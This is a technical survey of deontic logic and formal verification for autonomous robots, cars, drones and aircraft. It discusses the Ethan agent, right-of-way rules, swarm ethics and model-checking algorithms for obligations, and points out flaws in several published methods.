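In September 2026, Waldner and colleagues tested whether defeasible deontic logic can steer a robot while it plans. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The cube is banned from the central cell, but visiting a yellow cell first turns a sign green and lifts the ban.

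The planner builds a tree of possible pushes, up to three steps deep. A learned model predicts the result of each push from camera images, and small trained models called probes extract the cube's predicted position. The legal layer treats these predictions as facts. Waldner and colleagues compared three agents on 400 runs each. The "social" agent discards every push that the law forbids, the "deviant" agent adds a penalty for each violation, and the "realistic" agent ignores the law.

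The social agent kept the whole cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. But it reached its goal in only 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the realistic agent and 95.8% for the deviant one. It also responded to the sign, entering the central cell on 7.4% of its opportunities when entry was forbidden and on 53.5% when it was permitted.

Most of the failures came from perception. When the same planner received the cube's true position, it complied with the law in 93% of runs. The predictions were off by 3.1 centimetres on average, and by more than a cell in the worst 1% of cases. Adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised the social agent's compliance to 88.7% and helped the agent reach its goal more often.

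Perception errors also triggered duties to correct violations that had never happened. One rule required a cube in the forbidden cell to move to the nearest legal cell. It took effect 129 times for the social agent, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the forbidden cell. A car with the same fault might swerve because it wrongly detected that it had left its lane.

The rule did work in a separate test where the law changed. At the third step, Waldner and colleagues added a new rule that sent each cube back to its starting cell. By then 152 of the 400 cubes were in the centre, most of them lawfully, under a permission that had just ended. One step later, 114 of the 152 were back in a legal cell.

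The experiment also included a true conflict. One rule requires the cube to be in the central cell when there is a red sign, another forbids it, and neither has priority. A further rule then requires the arm to stop moving, and the social agent always complied. Stopping is safe for an arm on a table, but if α stops, it blocks the ambulance.

The same runs can give different compliance rates depending on how a rule is defined in physical terms. The social agent stayed out of the forbidden cell along its whole path in 94.8% of runs if only the centre of the cube counts, but in 65.5% if any part of the cube counts. A ban on crossing a solid line has the same ambiguity, since it could apply as soon as a tyre touches the paint or only when most of the car is across. Waldner and colleagues want legislators to specify the measure they intend for each rule.

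The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, which would be fast enough for a car, but the rest of the planner took 12.5 seconds for each push, which would be too slow.

### Reports that contradict each other

α may have its priorities in order and still receive incompatible advice from other machines. Suppose α's camera shows an empty opposite lane, so its planner recommends crossing. The ambulance, whose camera is higher up, reports an approaching motorcycle and recommends that α stay. A roadside sensor reports that low sun has blinded α's camera.

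*Automated Argument Adjudication to Solve Ethical Problems in Multi-Agent Environments*, by Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Michael Giancola (2021), describes an adjudicator agent that receives reports from several other agents and must decide even when their reports conflict. One agent may report that a statement is true, another that it is false, and a third that neither should be believed. The adjudicator builds competing formal arguments from the reports, takes their likelihood into account, and gives humans a recommendation that is correct relative to a chosen set of ethical principles.

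Comparing arguments can resolve a conflict that a vote would leave tied. In α's case, there is one report that the lane is empty, from α's camera, and one that it isn't, from the ambulance. The roadside sensor provides no evidence about the motorcycle, but it removes the reason for believing the camera. No argument then counters the ambulance's, so α should stay until the motorcycle has passed.

This helps only if the vehicles have an adjudicator whose decision they accept, and it has enough time to decide. Cars from different companies have no common adjudicator. If each car runs its own, a message that reaches α but not β can lead them to incompatible conclusions, even if both reason correctly.

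The alternative is to agree beforehand on how to resolve conflicts. *Rules of the Road*, by Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, proposes a protocol that every vehicle must follow. Each car picks its intended action from an ordered rulebook, and further conditions determine whether it has precedence to carry the action out. If all the cars comply, the protocol guarantees safety in any traffic, but it guarantees progress for every car only in sparse traffic. The ambulance might therefore still be stuck in a dense queue.

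## Autonomous aircraft and the rules of the air

If a car has no acceptable manoeuvre, it can usually stop, even if stopping blocks an ambulance. An aeroplane needs forward speed to stay up, so its planner must always choose some course, and in an emergency every course may break a rule. Many drones can hover, but only until the battery runs down.

Aviation does have short right-of-way rules that vary little between countries. In the EU they are part of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012), which is still in force. The British version, the CAA's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way*, comes from the Civil Aviation Authority and includes these rules:

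- An aircraft that has the right of way keeps its heading and speed.
- When two aircraft converge at about the same level, the one that has the other on its right gives way, with some exceptions.
- When two aircraft approach head-on, or nearly so, and might collide, each turns right.

The rules of the air are harder to formalise than they look. The full British rules run to about 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) points out that some passages have several possible readings. For example, a designer has to decide how many degrees off the nose still count as "nearly" head-on.

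Pilots are also expected to know when to depart from the rules. Thomas Dubot of ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, notes in *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace* that the rules themselves let a pilot do so in the interest of safety. Under the South African version, in acts.co.za's *Right of way*, having the right of way never relieves a pilot of the responsibility to do whatever will best avert a collision. An autonomous aircraft needs its own way to decide when to depart from the rules and what to do instead.

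Dubot also cites an estimate that only 30% of the regulations for manned aviation apply unchanged to unmanned aircraft, while 54% may apply or need revision and 16% don't apply. One difference is that an unmanned aircraft has nobody on board, so a controlled crash in an empty place may be the best way to protect people.

### How Ethan chooses a plan

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, then at the University of Liverpool, designed a system for situations where following the rules no longer works. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013) introduced it as Ethan, a language for programming the agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended the work in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016).

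An Ethan program is a BDI agent, which chooses its plans from explicit beliefs, desires (its long-term aims) and intentions (the aims it is currently pursuing). It makes the high-level decisions and leaves the flying to conventional control software. It works as follows:

1. In normal operation, the agent uses plans that its programmers wrote in advance. Dennis and colleagues assume that engineers have verified these plans against the rules of the air, and that they are therefore ethical.
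2. If no plan applies, or a plan hasn't achieved its goal, the agent asks a separate planner for new ones. It doesn't repeat a plan that it has already tried for the same goal.
3. The planner attaches to each new plan a list of the ethical concerns that the plan might violate.
4. The agent carries out the most ethical plan on offer. If that fails, it tries the next.

The agent compares plans using an ethical policy, which ranks concerns by how grave it is to violate them. The general concerns are to avoid harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Whether an action violates them depends on the phase of flight. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The programmer therefore writes a separate list of specific concerns for each phase and gives each concern a numerical rank. Here, a higher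 number always means a graver violation.

To compare two plans, find the gravest rank at which they violate different numbers of concerns. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is more ethical. (The published definition is looser. Read literally, when two concerns share a rank, it can make each of two plans more ethical than the other.)

### Brake failure on the runway

In the first test case, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed into the area on the right. The planner offers three routes:

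| Route | Concerns it may violate, with ranks | Gravest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with a person (3) | 3 |
| Straight on | collision with a manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

Turning left and turning right both risk damaging the aircraft, so that concern gives no reason to prefer either. Turning left also risks hitting the lights, but turning right risks hitting a person, which is graver, so left is better. Going straight on violates only one concern, but it is the gravest, so the aircraft turns left.

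A system that added up the ranks would also turn left, with a total of 3, but would score the other two routes 4 each. In Ethan, several minor violations never outweigh a grave one.

However, Ethan only checks whether a plan might violate a concern, not how badly or how probably. Suppose a second person is standing far off to the left, where the aircraft has a tiny chance of hitting them. The planner would then list "collision with a person" as a risk of both turns. Because the left turn would also risk hitting the lights, the aircraft would turn right, towards the person nearby.

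Rank 1 is the gravest in the code that Dennis and colleagues print for this case, but the least grave in their text. If a programmer combined the code's numbers with the text's definition, the autonomous aircraft would continue straight into the manned aircraft.

### An intruder and a lack of fuel

The second case begins in the air. An unknown aircraft approaches head-on, flown by a malicious intruder or perhaps a badly trained pilot. The agent follows the rules and turns right, but the intruder stays on a collision course. All the agent's verified plans would have it turn right again, so it asks for new ones:

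- Turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule (2).
- Make an emergency landing, which breaks the 500-foot rule on low flying (2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (3) and other aircraft (4).
- Return to base, which risks hitting other aircraft (4).

The agent turns left first. The intruder matches the turn again, so the agent returns to base, which works.

In the third case, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. All three available sites require it to break the 500-foot rule (2). Landing in a field with power lines also risks damaging critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3) and the aircraft itself (1). Landing in a field with people risks hitting them (5). Landing on an empty public road risks damaging infrastructure (4). The agent chooses the road because landing there has the same gravest risk as landing near the power lines, damage to infrastructure,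 but doesn't endanger other objects on the ground.

The ranks in these cases depart from Dennis and colleagues' general policy, which ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property. In the brake-failure case, hitting the runway lights is ranked as worse than damaging the aircraft. This reversal doesn't change the outcome there, but a designer who approved only the general policy might not expect it.

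### What the checks established

Dennis and colleagues tested Ethan by model checking, in which a computer explores every possible run of a modelled system. In the intruder case, they let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, and let each of the three new plans succeed or fail. They then checked four formulas, one for each concern φ:

□(B concern(φ) → B others-violate(L))

B means "the agent believes", and L is a list containing φ and concerns at least as serious. The formula means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan violates φ, it also believes that every other untried plan violates something in L. All four formulas were true. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

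These formulas show that the agent doesn't violate a grave concern when an untried plan would violate only lesser ones, but not that it always picks the best plan. Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent makes an emergency landing instead of returning to base. It would violate three concerns instead of one, but all four formulas would still be true, because returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft, and that concern is on every list. Dennis and colleagues say that more formulas of this kind can show that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

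Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes a broader check that covered every combination of violated concerns without specifying the plans, and confirmed that the aircraft always chose the least unethical plan. Another check fixed the landing sites and varied which were available. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) explain that this second check tested, for example, whether the aircraft landed on a road only when there was no empty field. Their version of the case uses only the four general concerns. The road and the field with power lines therefore rank equally, because each violates only the concern about property.

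All these results depend on the agent's beliefs. If the planner doesn't notice the person beside the runway, the agent may run them over while fully complying with its policy. In the original cases, stand-in planners supplied fixed plans for each scenario. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) acknowledges that Ethan, like most such systems, received this information in a convenient form, and that gathering it is a largely unexplored problem. The paper also says that most of these systems had to compromise on real-time reasoning.

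*Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026) describes a simulated drone that uses logic programming to revise its plans when a task fails or data is missing.

### All concerns at once

Ethan's ranking resembles a set of contrary-to-duty obligations. But Dennis and colleagues point out that such obligations apply only after a violation, while Ethan's concerns all apply at once. For example, the aircraft with failed brakes ought to avoid the lights even while it is avoiding the person.

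If the aircraft hit the lights, it would have a contrary-to-duty obligation to warn the control tower about broken glass. This duty doesn't exist before the collision, so it doesn't belong in a ranking of concerns. A programmer would have to add it as a separate plan that begins when the aircraft believes it has hit something.

The ranking also treats a departure from the rules of the air as a minor violation. When the agent turns left to escape the intruder, its record shows a breach of the turn-right rule. But the law allows such departures in the interest of safety, so a human pilot who did the same may have broken no rule. An investigator comparing the two records would need to correct for this difference.

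### Two aircraft head-on

Ethan treats the intruder as part of the environment. Suppose instead that aircraft α meets aircraft β, and both must choose at the same moment whether to turn left or right. They pass safely if both turn right or both turn left, but if one turns right and the other left, they move to the same side and collide.

| | β turns right | β turns left |
|---|---|---|
| α turns right | 1 | 0 |
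| α turns left | 0 | 1 |

This is the problem of the two drivers on the one-lane road, except that safety now requires both to do the same thing. As before, neither has a duty under DAU to turn a particular way, but together they ought to see to it that they turn the same way.

A rule for the aircraft is much easier to write because both can follow the same instruction, whereas the drivers' rule has to distinguish between the drivers. α only needs to know that β is there and follows the rule.

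The turn-right rule gives the pair a plan with one joint action. The values do not favor turning right over turning left, and a worldwide turn-left rule would work equally well. Under DAU, α's duty to turn right still depends on β turning right, but the rule gives α good reason to assume that β will.

The rule for converging aircraft has to distinguish between them, because only the one with the other on its right gives way. If one is heading north and the other is approaching from the east, the northbound aircraft gives way. When they are almost head-on, though, a small error in the measured bearing could place each on the other's left, and both would keep their course. The head-on rule avoids this by covering aircraft that are only approximately head-on and requiring both to turn.

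Now suppose α and β both run Ethan. Each turns right, then waits for a set time to see whether the danger has passed. If α's wait is shorter, it may decide the turn has failed while the two are still moving apart. It then follows its next plan, which is to turn left, while β is still turning right, so both head for the same side. If both had abandoned the right turn at the same instant, both would have turned left and passed safely.

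Trying the next plan makes sense against an intruder that ignores the rules, but it can undo the coordination between two aircraft that follow them. α should therefore not reverse its turn unless β has agreed to the change or α has good evidence that β isn't turning right.

### Keeping the policy private

Ethan could send its whole policy to the planner and get back the best plan. Dennis and colleagues chose not to do this because it would reveal the aircraft's policy, which they consider undesirable in some cases. Instead, the agent sends its current goal and the relevant concerns, and ranks the plans itself. They suggest a similar arrangement for unfamiliar places, where the aircraft would send its general concerns to a local agent and learn what counts as violating them there.

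There is good reason for some secrecy about an unmanned aircraft's avoidance policy. A malicious pilot who knew that the aircraft would do almost anything to avoid a manned one could drive it away by flying at it. A regulator must still see the policy, because otherwise nobody can verify that the aircraft follows it.

Other aircraft are a harder case. As long as α follows the rules of the air, β can predict what α will do without knowing α's policy. But Ethan uses the policy exactly when the rules have stopped working, so β cannot predict α's behavior when prediction matters most.

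Different designers may well choose different policies. In the fuel case, Ethan ranks breaking the 500-foot rule as worse than damaging the aircraft. Dubot proposes eight rules for autonomous aircraft and ranks protecting the aircraft and other property above meeting airspace requirements.

Suppose α and β meet between tall buildings and can't turn. Each can climb into icy cloud, which may damage it, or descend below 500 feet, which breaks a rule. They avoid a collision only if one climbs and the other descends. Neither knows what the other will do, so both options carry the same risk of collision, and each aircraft chooses by the lesser concerns, damage and rule-breaking. An aircraft with Ethan's ranks climbs, and one that follows Dubot's order descends. The two aircraft collide if they have the same policy and pass safely if they happen to have different ones.

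Publishing the policies would let two identical aircraft foresee the collision, but they would still need to communicate or follow a rule such as "the lower aircraft descends" to avoid it.

Dubot's fourth rule requires an aircraft to behave predictably, based on its route and on alternatives programmed in advance. Only protecting people, obeying authorised orders, and protecting the aircraft and other property take priority over this rule. The rule suggests a compromise in which α keeps its ranks private but files the sequence of manoeuvres it will try in an emergency. β needs to know that α will climb after a failed turn, but not why. Ethan would have to be changed to do this, because it gets its new plans during the emergency. It could at least announce each plan as it starts it.

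A filed sequence can also conflict with the rules of the air. Dubot doesn't rank predictability against right of way, so if α has filed a left turn and meets another aircraft head-on, his list doesn't determine which way α should go. Dennis lists reasoning about several agents as an open question in the field.

### Rules for several drones

*A model to coordinate UAVs in urban environments using defeasible logic*, by Lam, Thakur and colleagues, combines defeasible logic, in which stronger rules override weaker ones, with a simulation of drones in a city. The simulation converts what a drone perceives into simple statements. The logic derives a decision from them, and the drone carries it out. *Towards a model of UAVs navigation in urban canyon through defeasible logic*, by Lam and Governatori, applies the approach to route planning.

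An exception can disrupt a rule that coordinates two drones. Suppose a designer writes the head-on rule and an exception for walls:

- r₁: head-on ⇒_O turn right
- r₂: wall on the right ⇒_O don't turn right
- r₂ > r₁

α is flying north along a street with a wall on its right, and meets β coming south with open space on its right. α ought not to turn right, while β still ought to. If α turns left instead, they collide, although both have followed the rules. β has to know about the wall on α's side as well, which means that the drones need to exchange messages or share a map.

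*DUCK* (Deb, Dix and colleagues, 2023) is a simulator for defending a city against terrorist drones. A blue team of drones, cameras and a headquarters protects the city from a red team. Each drone has its own deontic rules. For example, a blue drone may fire at a red drone within range but must not fire at the city. *Probabilistic Agent Programs*, which uses the same type of rules, also has an operator for waiving an obligation. A headquarters could use this operator to release one drone from a duty that another has taken over.

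(DUCK's printed rule permits a drone to fire if its payload is at least zero, so a drone with nothing left to fire still has permission. The rule should require more than zero.)

At each step, the agents communicate, and then each looks for a Pareto-optimal set of actions, meaning that no other allowed set would do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Some objectives are local, such as protecting a drone's assigned blocks, and others cover the whole city. The simulator then determines, partly by chance, which attempted actions succeed.

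Even so, two blue drones may both fire at the same attacker while another gets through. The headquarters can prevent this by assigning each drone a target, much as a group plan gives each member a part. Deb and colleagues demonstrate how the simulator works but don't report how well the defence performs.

### A swarm that herds birds

*Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering*, a preprint posted in September 2026, is about a swarm of drones that drives birds away from Sydney airport's runways. A simulated traffic management system covers an area of 20 by 20 kilometres. The drones have to get close enough to move the birds without making them panic and get hurt.

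The preprint identifies three kinds of moral tension. A drone's mission may conflict with the birds' welfare. Two ethical theories may disagree, for instance over whether a drone should briefly frighten the birds to get them to safety before dark. And a drone may act on a good principle but appear to act badly, for instance if the mission leader orders it to advance and it holds back out of fairness because other drones have done less work.

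The drones compare their options by penalty scores. Injuries score between 121 and 130, and poor flocking between 41 and 70. One proposed method divides the flocking penalty by the injury penalty. Only injuries count when this ratio is below 0.4, but flocking begins to count as well once the ratio is higher. With a flocking penalty of 60 and an injury penalty of 121, the ratio is about 0.5, so the drone looks for a compromise.

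Under the preprint's method, a drone may accept a greater risk of injuries because the formation is already bad. Ethan would never allow this if it ranked injuries above flocking. The preprint's method is more flexible, and a scattered swarm can itself be dangerous, but a designer who wants to rule out this trade-off should rank injuries strictly above lesser concerns and allow compromises only among those.

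Fairness can also let the birds reach the runway, because no drone approaches them if each waits for the others to do their share. Negotiation could settle who goes first, but the preprint rejects it as too demanding for large swarms and proposes arbitrators, each responsible for one type of conflict. This may suit a swarm with a single operator, but companies whose drones fly together would first have to agree on the arbitrators. The preprint doesn't test its design experimentally.

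Under Dubot's seventh rule, an autonomous aircraft shouldn't significantly reduce the performance of the traffic system, including its safety and capacity, unless it must do so to protect people or property or to obey orders. One drone's detour rarely has a significant effect, but a hundred drones making the same detour could close a route, so the traffic manager needs to set a limit for all of them.

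### Air taxis and people on the ground

Air taxis will carry passengers through the same crowded airspace. Patterson reports in *How Will Self-Flying Aircraft Make Ethical Choices?* that developers are working on better ways to detect and avoid other aircraft, and on automation that follows fixed rules, often with human oversight. With no pilot on board, people on the ground have to provide that oversight. Developers are also exploring an "ethical ordering" of decisions, which sounds much like Ethan's ranking.

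How much a supervisor on the ground can usefully decide depends on the time available. Patterson imagines an air taxi flying over Los Angeles at 125 miles per hour in 2040, when another passenger aircraft appears on a collision course and heavy traffic leaves no safe way out. If both were flying head-on at that speed, they would close a one-kilometre gap in about nine seconds. In that time, a supervisor would have to notice the alarm, understand the traffic and choose a manoeuvre, possibly while someone at another company did the same for the other aircraft. The aircraft therefore have to choose their manoeuvres on board, using rules they share. A supervisor could help more when an aircraft is low on fuel but still has a few minutes left, for instance by checking whether the road below is empty.

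## Checking by computer whether a system has an obligation

The designers of an air taxi need to know before it flies what the values and rules they gave it oblige it to do, for example when it has nine seconds to avoid a collision. A person can work this out by hand for two drivers on a one-lane road, but real control software has too many possible histories for that. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published an algorithm that derives obligations in DAU by model checking. A year later they extended it to conditional obligations and tried it on a controller for self-driving cars.

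### Having an obligation and meeting it

The algorithm tests whether a car has an obligation, not whether the car meets it. In DAU, car α has an obligation to yield when all its optimal actions guarantee that it yields, and which actions are optimal depends on the values in the model. Whether α meets the obligation depends on what it does. If yielding is the only optimal action but a faulty controller makes α push in, α still has the obligation but violates it.

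The opposite case, in which a controller always yields although its values don't oblige it to, is easier to overlook. The controller would pass every test drive, but an update that made the car pursue its values more efficiently could stop it from yielding.

For Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, a system designer gives the car the right obligations, and a control engineer then builds a controller that meets them. Checking that the obligations are right comes first, because there is no point in meeting the wrong ones. The second check is whether the system meets its obligations. The checks on Ethan were of this kind, since they tested whether an agent's choices followed a ranking its programmers had supplied. An agent that always acts optimally meets all its obligations, as Makarova and Abbas also note, but real controllers only approximate the optimum.

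### The stit automaton

The algorithm works on a stit automaton, which has:

- a finite set of states, each labelled with the basic statements that are true in it;
- a set of actions, some of which are available in each state;
- transitions, which show where each action may lead;
- a weight on each transition, which says how good that step is;
- an accumulation rule, which turns the weights along an endless run into one value.

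An action can have several transitions, because its outcome also depends on the road and on other vehicles. But two actions must not lead from one state to the same next state, since a history would then belong to both. If braking and coasting can each stop the car, the designer needs two "stopped" states.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider three accumulation rules. The minimum rule takes the lowest weight on the run. If the weights are times to collision, this is the shortest time to collision during the run. The discounted sum is w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less. The third rule is the long-run average of the weights. Plain addition doesn't work because if every step has the same positive weight, for example, every run has infinite value and all futures are equally good.

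The rule affects which duties a car has. Suppose α, under the minimum rule, has just come within half a second of a crash. Every history it can still follow is now worth at most 0.5, so staying two seconds from a collision is no better than staying one second away, and α has no duty to choose the larger margin. The algorithm would find such a duty anyway, because it scores histories only from the car's current state onward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that this discrepancy can't arise with the discounted sum or the long-run average.

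### How the algorithm works

Given a state and a formula A, the algorithm determines whether α ought to see to it that A:

1. List the actions available in the state.
2. For each action, build a version of the automaton in which every run begins with that action.
3. Find the highest and lowest values that such a run can have.
4. Discard every action whose highest value is below another action's lowest value.
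5. For each remaining action, use an ordinary model checker to test whether A is true on every run that begins with it. If all of them pass, α has the obligation.

In the second step, the algorithm deletes the other actions from the starting state for the first visit only, so that α can still choose them on later visits.

Suppose yielding leads to values between 6 and 9, and pushing in leads to values between 0 and 4. The algorithm discards pushing in. If no run that begins with yielding has a collision at the next moment, α ought to avoid a collision at the next moment.

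The fourth step mishandles ties. For the car behind a lorry, keeping its distance (always worth 10) dominates tailgating (worth 10 or 0). But tailgating's highest value isn't below 10, so the algorithm keeps both actions and finds no duty to avoid the crash. The algorithm should also discard an action whose highest value equals another's lowest, unless every run of both actions has that same value.

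The ranges also tend to be wide, because they cover everything that α and the others might do later. If γ is 0.9 and all later weights lie between 0 and 1, the steps after the first can add anything from 0 to 9. To make yielding the only surviving action, the designer may have to set its weight more than 9 higher than the weight of pushing in.

### What a check costs

Leaving out a constant factor of 2, the running time grows at most in proportion to

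σ · (|T| + c + |T| · 2^|φ|).

- **σ** is the largest number of transitions out of any state. It limits the number of actions, and the algorithm repeats its work for each action.
- **|T|** is the number of states and transitions. On its own, it is the cost of copying the automaton.
- **c** is the cost of finding the highest and lowest values, which depends on the accumulation rule. For discounted sums, the program solves a Markov decision process. For the minimum, it examines every simple loop in which a run can end, and an automaton can have exponentially many of those.
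- **|T| · 2^|φ|** is the cost of the ordinary model checking, where |φ| is the length of the formula. Each additional symbol can double it.

Formulas about driving are usually short, so the size of the automaton matters more in practice.

Checking a conditional obligation takes much more computation. The program has to find the runs on which the condition is true, so it must be possible to settle the condition within a fixed number of steps, τ. The program may have to examine σ^τ partial runs, where σ is the number of transitions from each state. With four transitions from each state and a condition that covers ten steps, that is about a million partial runs.

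### The highway controller

For their case study, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose a controller that Alain Girault published in 2004. It lets a car merge onto a motorway, cruise and exit. If every car uses it, none collide, and each car either completes its manoeuvre or safely abandons it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas modelled one such car, α, among others that may not have the controller, so α can end up in a collision from any state except the one in which it has given up entering.

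They first confirmed three facts about what is possible, none of which establishes a duty: α can get onto the motorway, it can reach the exit lane within four steps, and it has at least one future without a collision.

The obvious duty, that α ensure it never collides (⊙[α cstit: □¬collision]), does not hold in any state from which a collision is possible. A reckless driver might hit α whatever it does, so none of its actions guarantees that it never collides. For the same reason, α has no duty to avoid a collision even at the next moment.

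α does not have a duty never to collide, even on the condition that no collision ever occurs, because a conditional duty still requires an action that guarantees the result on all its histories, and α has no such action. The conditional algorithm doesn't strictly cover this case, since "never" can't be settled within a fixed number of steps, but the answer follows directly from the definition. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the group.

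They also checked permissions. Suppose α is an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the motorway early. It is permitted to reach the exit lane within four steps. It is also permitted to drive assertively, meaning that it need not deliberately wait for the right of way, but this permission holds only for a trivial reason. In passEntry, the state where they checked this, α waits on every possible run, so it can't wait deliberately. α is therefore permitted to drive assertively even though it has no way of doing so.

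### Changing the model and the weights

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the automaton so that α can merge in a "civil" way, after which it always yields, or in an "uncivil" way, after which it may refuse to. They also added a second car, β, which normally avoids α. A collision now happens only if α refuses to yield and β chooses to be aggressive.

α still has no duty from the start never to collide. But in passEntry, it now has a duty to avoid a collision at the next moment, because yielding guarantees this and they gave yielding a high enough weight to make it the only optimal action. With a second set of weights, which made refusing to yield optimal too, the duty disappeared again:

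| In passEntry | Original model | Changed model | Changed model, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid a collision at the next moment | no | yes | no |
| Permission to drive assertively | yes, trivially | no | yes |
| Permission to drive aggressively | no | no | yes |

"Aggressively" here means that α deliberately ensures that it doesn't wait for the right of way. α's only alternative to yielding is to refuse, so any choice of weights that permits assertive driving also permits aggressive driving. To permit only assertive driving, the designer would need to add a third action, such as moving over only when β has enough room to slow down.

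The ambulance may lose its permission to exit early. After a civil merge, the best action is to keep cruising politely, so every optimal history keeps the ambulance on the motorway for at least one more moment. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this an ethically difficult position, because insisting on defensive driving takes away a permission the ambulance might need. One remedy would be to give the ambulance separate states for emergency runs, with their own weights. The check is useful because someone reading only the weights would probably miss the problem.

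### Two vehicles and the range test

The changed model includes β's behaviour, but the algorithm doesn't compare α's actions separately for each thing β might do. The lane change in which α can signal and β can make room shows the problem, here with smaller values:

| | β makes room | β keeps its place | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| α signals | 3 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| α doesn't signal | 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 |

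Signalling still dominates, so α ought to signal. But the ranges overlap, so the algorithm keeps both actions and returns the answer that α has no duty to signal.

The mistake is in one step of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's proof, which treats dominance as equivalent to one range lying entirely at or above another. This equivalence holds if α is the only agent and β is part of an unpredictable environment, but it fails if β is also an agent, because DAU then compares α's actions separately for each of β's choices. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas nevertheless apply the algorithm to automata that model several agents.

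The test can err only by keeping actions that are not optimal. It never discards an optimal action, because if one action's range lies entirely below another's, the lower action is worse whatever β does. Any duty the algorithm finds is therefore one α has, but the algorithm can miss duties. The permissions it finds are less reliable, because a permission is the absence of a contrary duty, which the algorithm may have missed. In this example, it would wrongly permit α not to signal.

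Comparing the ranges separately for each joint action of the other vehicles fixes the error. The original comparison is already correct for a group that includes every vehicle, because there are no other vehicles. On the one-lane road, the two drivers have four joint actions, worth 1, 0, 1 and 0. The algorithm discards the two that end in a crash and correctly finds that the pair ought to see to it that exactly one of them swerves. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas didn't run this kind of group check on the highway model, although they had identified collision avoidance as a group task.

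### Treating other vehicles as chance

Designers can keep a model small by treating other vehicles as part of the environment's randomness, as Makarova and Abbas do with all other agents.

The duty to signal can still hold when β's actions are assigned probabilities. If β makes room with probability p, the expected value of signalling is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and the expected value of not signalling is 2p. Signalling is therefore better by 1 for every value of p.

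This works only if p is the same for both actions. A Markov decision process stores separate probabilities for each action, and its definition doesn't require them to be equal. Suppose a company estimates them from recordings in which drivers mostly signalled in dense traffic, where only 20% of the others made room, and mostly didn't signal in light traffic, where 80% made room. Signalling is then worth 1.4 and not signalling 1.6, so α would have a duty not to signal, although signalling is better in both cases.

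Treating β as part of chance also removes any duty that α and β have together, because chance can't be a member of a group. A designer who checked each Waymo at a blocked junction this way could never find the duty the cars had as a group to let the ambulances through.

### How the model grows

Keeping every vehicle as an agent takes a lot of computation. The product of the automata can have a state for every combination of the vehicles' states. If each vehicle has ten states, two vehicles have 100 combinations and six have a million. With three options per vehicle, six vehicles also have 3⁶ = 729 joint actions in every state, so a product with all million states has at least 729 million transitions. Both |T| and σ in the complexity formula therefore grow exponentially with the number of vehicles.

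By comparison, the largest model in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* has 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state, and a little over three million transitions. It describes a single agent balancing a pole on a moving cart. On a laptop, checking a strategic obligation took 21 to 25 seconds for each formula with a published time, while checking whether the agent *could* ensure the same result took 47 to 63 seconds. Checking obligations was faster because the program first computes the best policy and deletes every transition that the policy doesn't use, which left fewer than 200,000.

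This shortcut can produce false duties. If several policies are equally good, the program picks one by a tie-breaking rule and checks only that one. If α assigns equal probability to β swerving and continuing on the one-lane road, α's own options tie and neither is a duty, but the program would find a duty to do whichever the rule selected. If β ran the same program with the same rule, it would find the same duty, and the two would crash if both complied. The paper mentions the remedy of requiring every optimal policy to satisfy the formula.

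### Tools that handle larger models

MCMAS, a model checker for systems with several agents, can handle far larger models because it represents sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing the states one by one. It can also check formulas in the deontic logic in which a designer sorts each agent's local states into permitted and forbidden ones.

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) applies MCMAS to two disaster-response teams of drones and human commanders. The model has 11 agents, including the environment, and about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states. MCMAS took about 9.5 seconds to check it against 31 formulas. One formula requires that if a drone loses contact with its server, the commander next orders another drone to stop. When a formula fails, MCMAS produces a run that violates it, so an engineer can see what went wrong.

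MCMAS didn't derive the drones' duties, however. The engineers gave each action a single consequence and each consequence a number. One principle permits only the action with the highest number, and another permits any action whose number isn't negative. Some of the formulas then test whether the model moves from each evaluation to the matching list of permitted actions. A drone's ranking of its actions doesn't depend on what the others choose at the same moment, so the actions don't need to be compared case by case.

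Ghosh and Smith's *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025) reports model-checking times for an unmanned aircraft that has to get past obstacles at an airport and take off. Ghosh and Smith label the aircraft's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, delete the transitions that involve a forbidden action, and pass the resulting model to the model checker NuSMV. They ran six queries on models with 3 to 40 obstacles. Each query took about 41 to 116 milliseconds, and the times rose only slightly with the number of obstacles.

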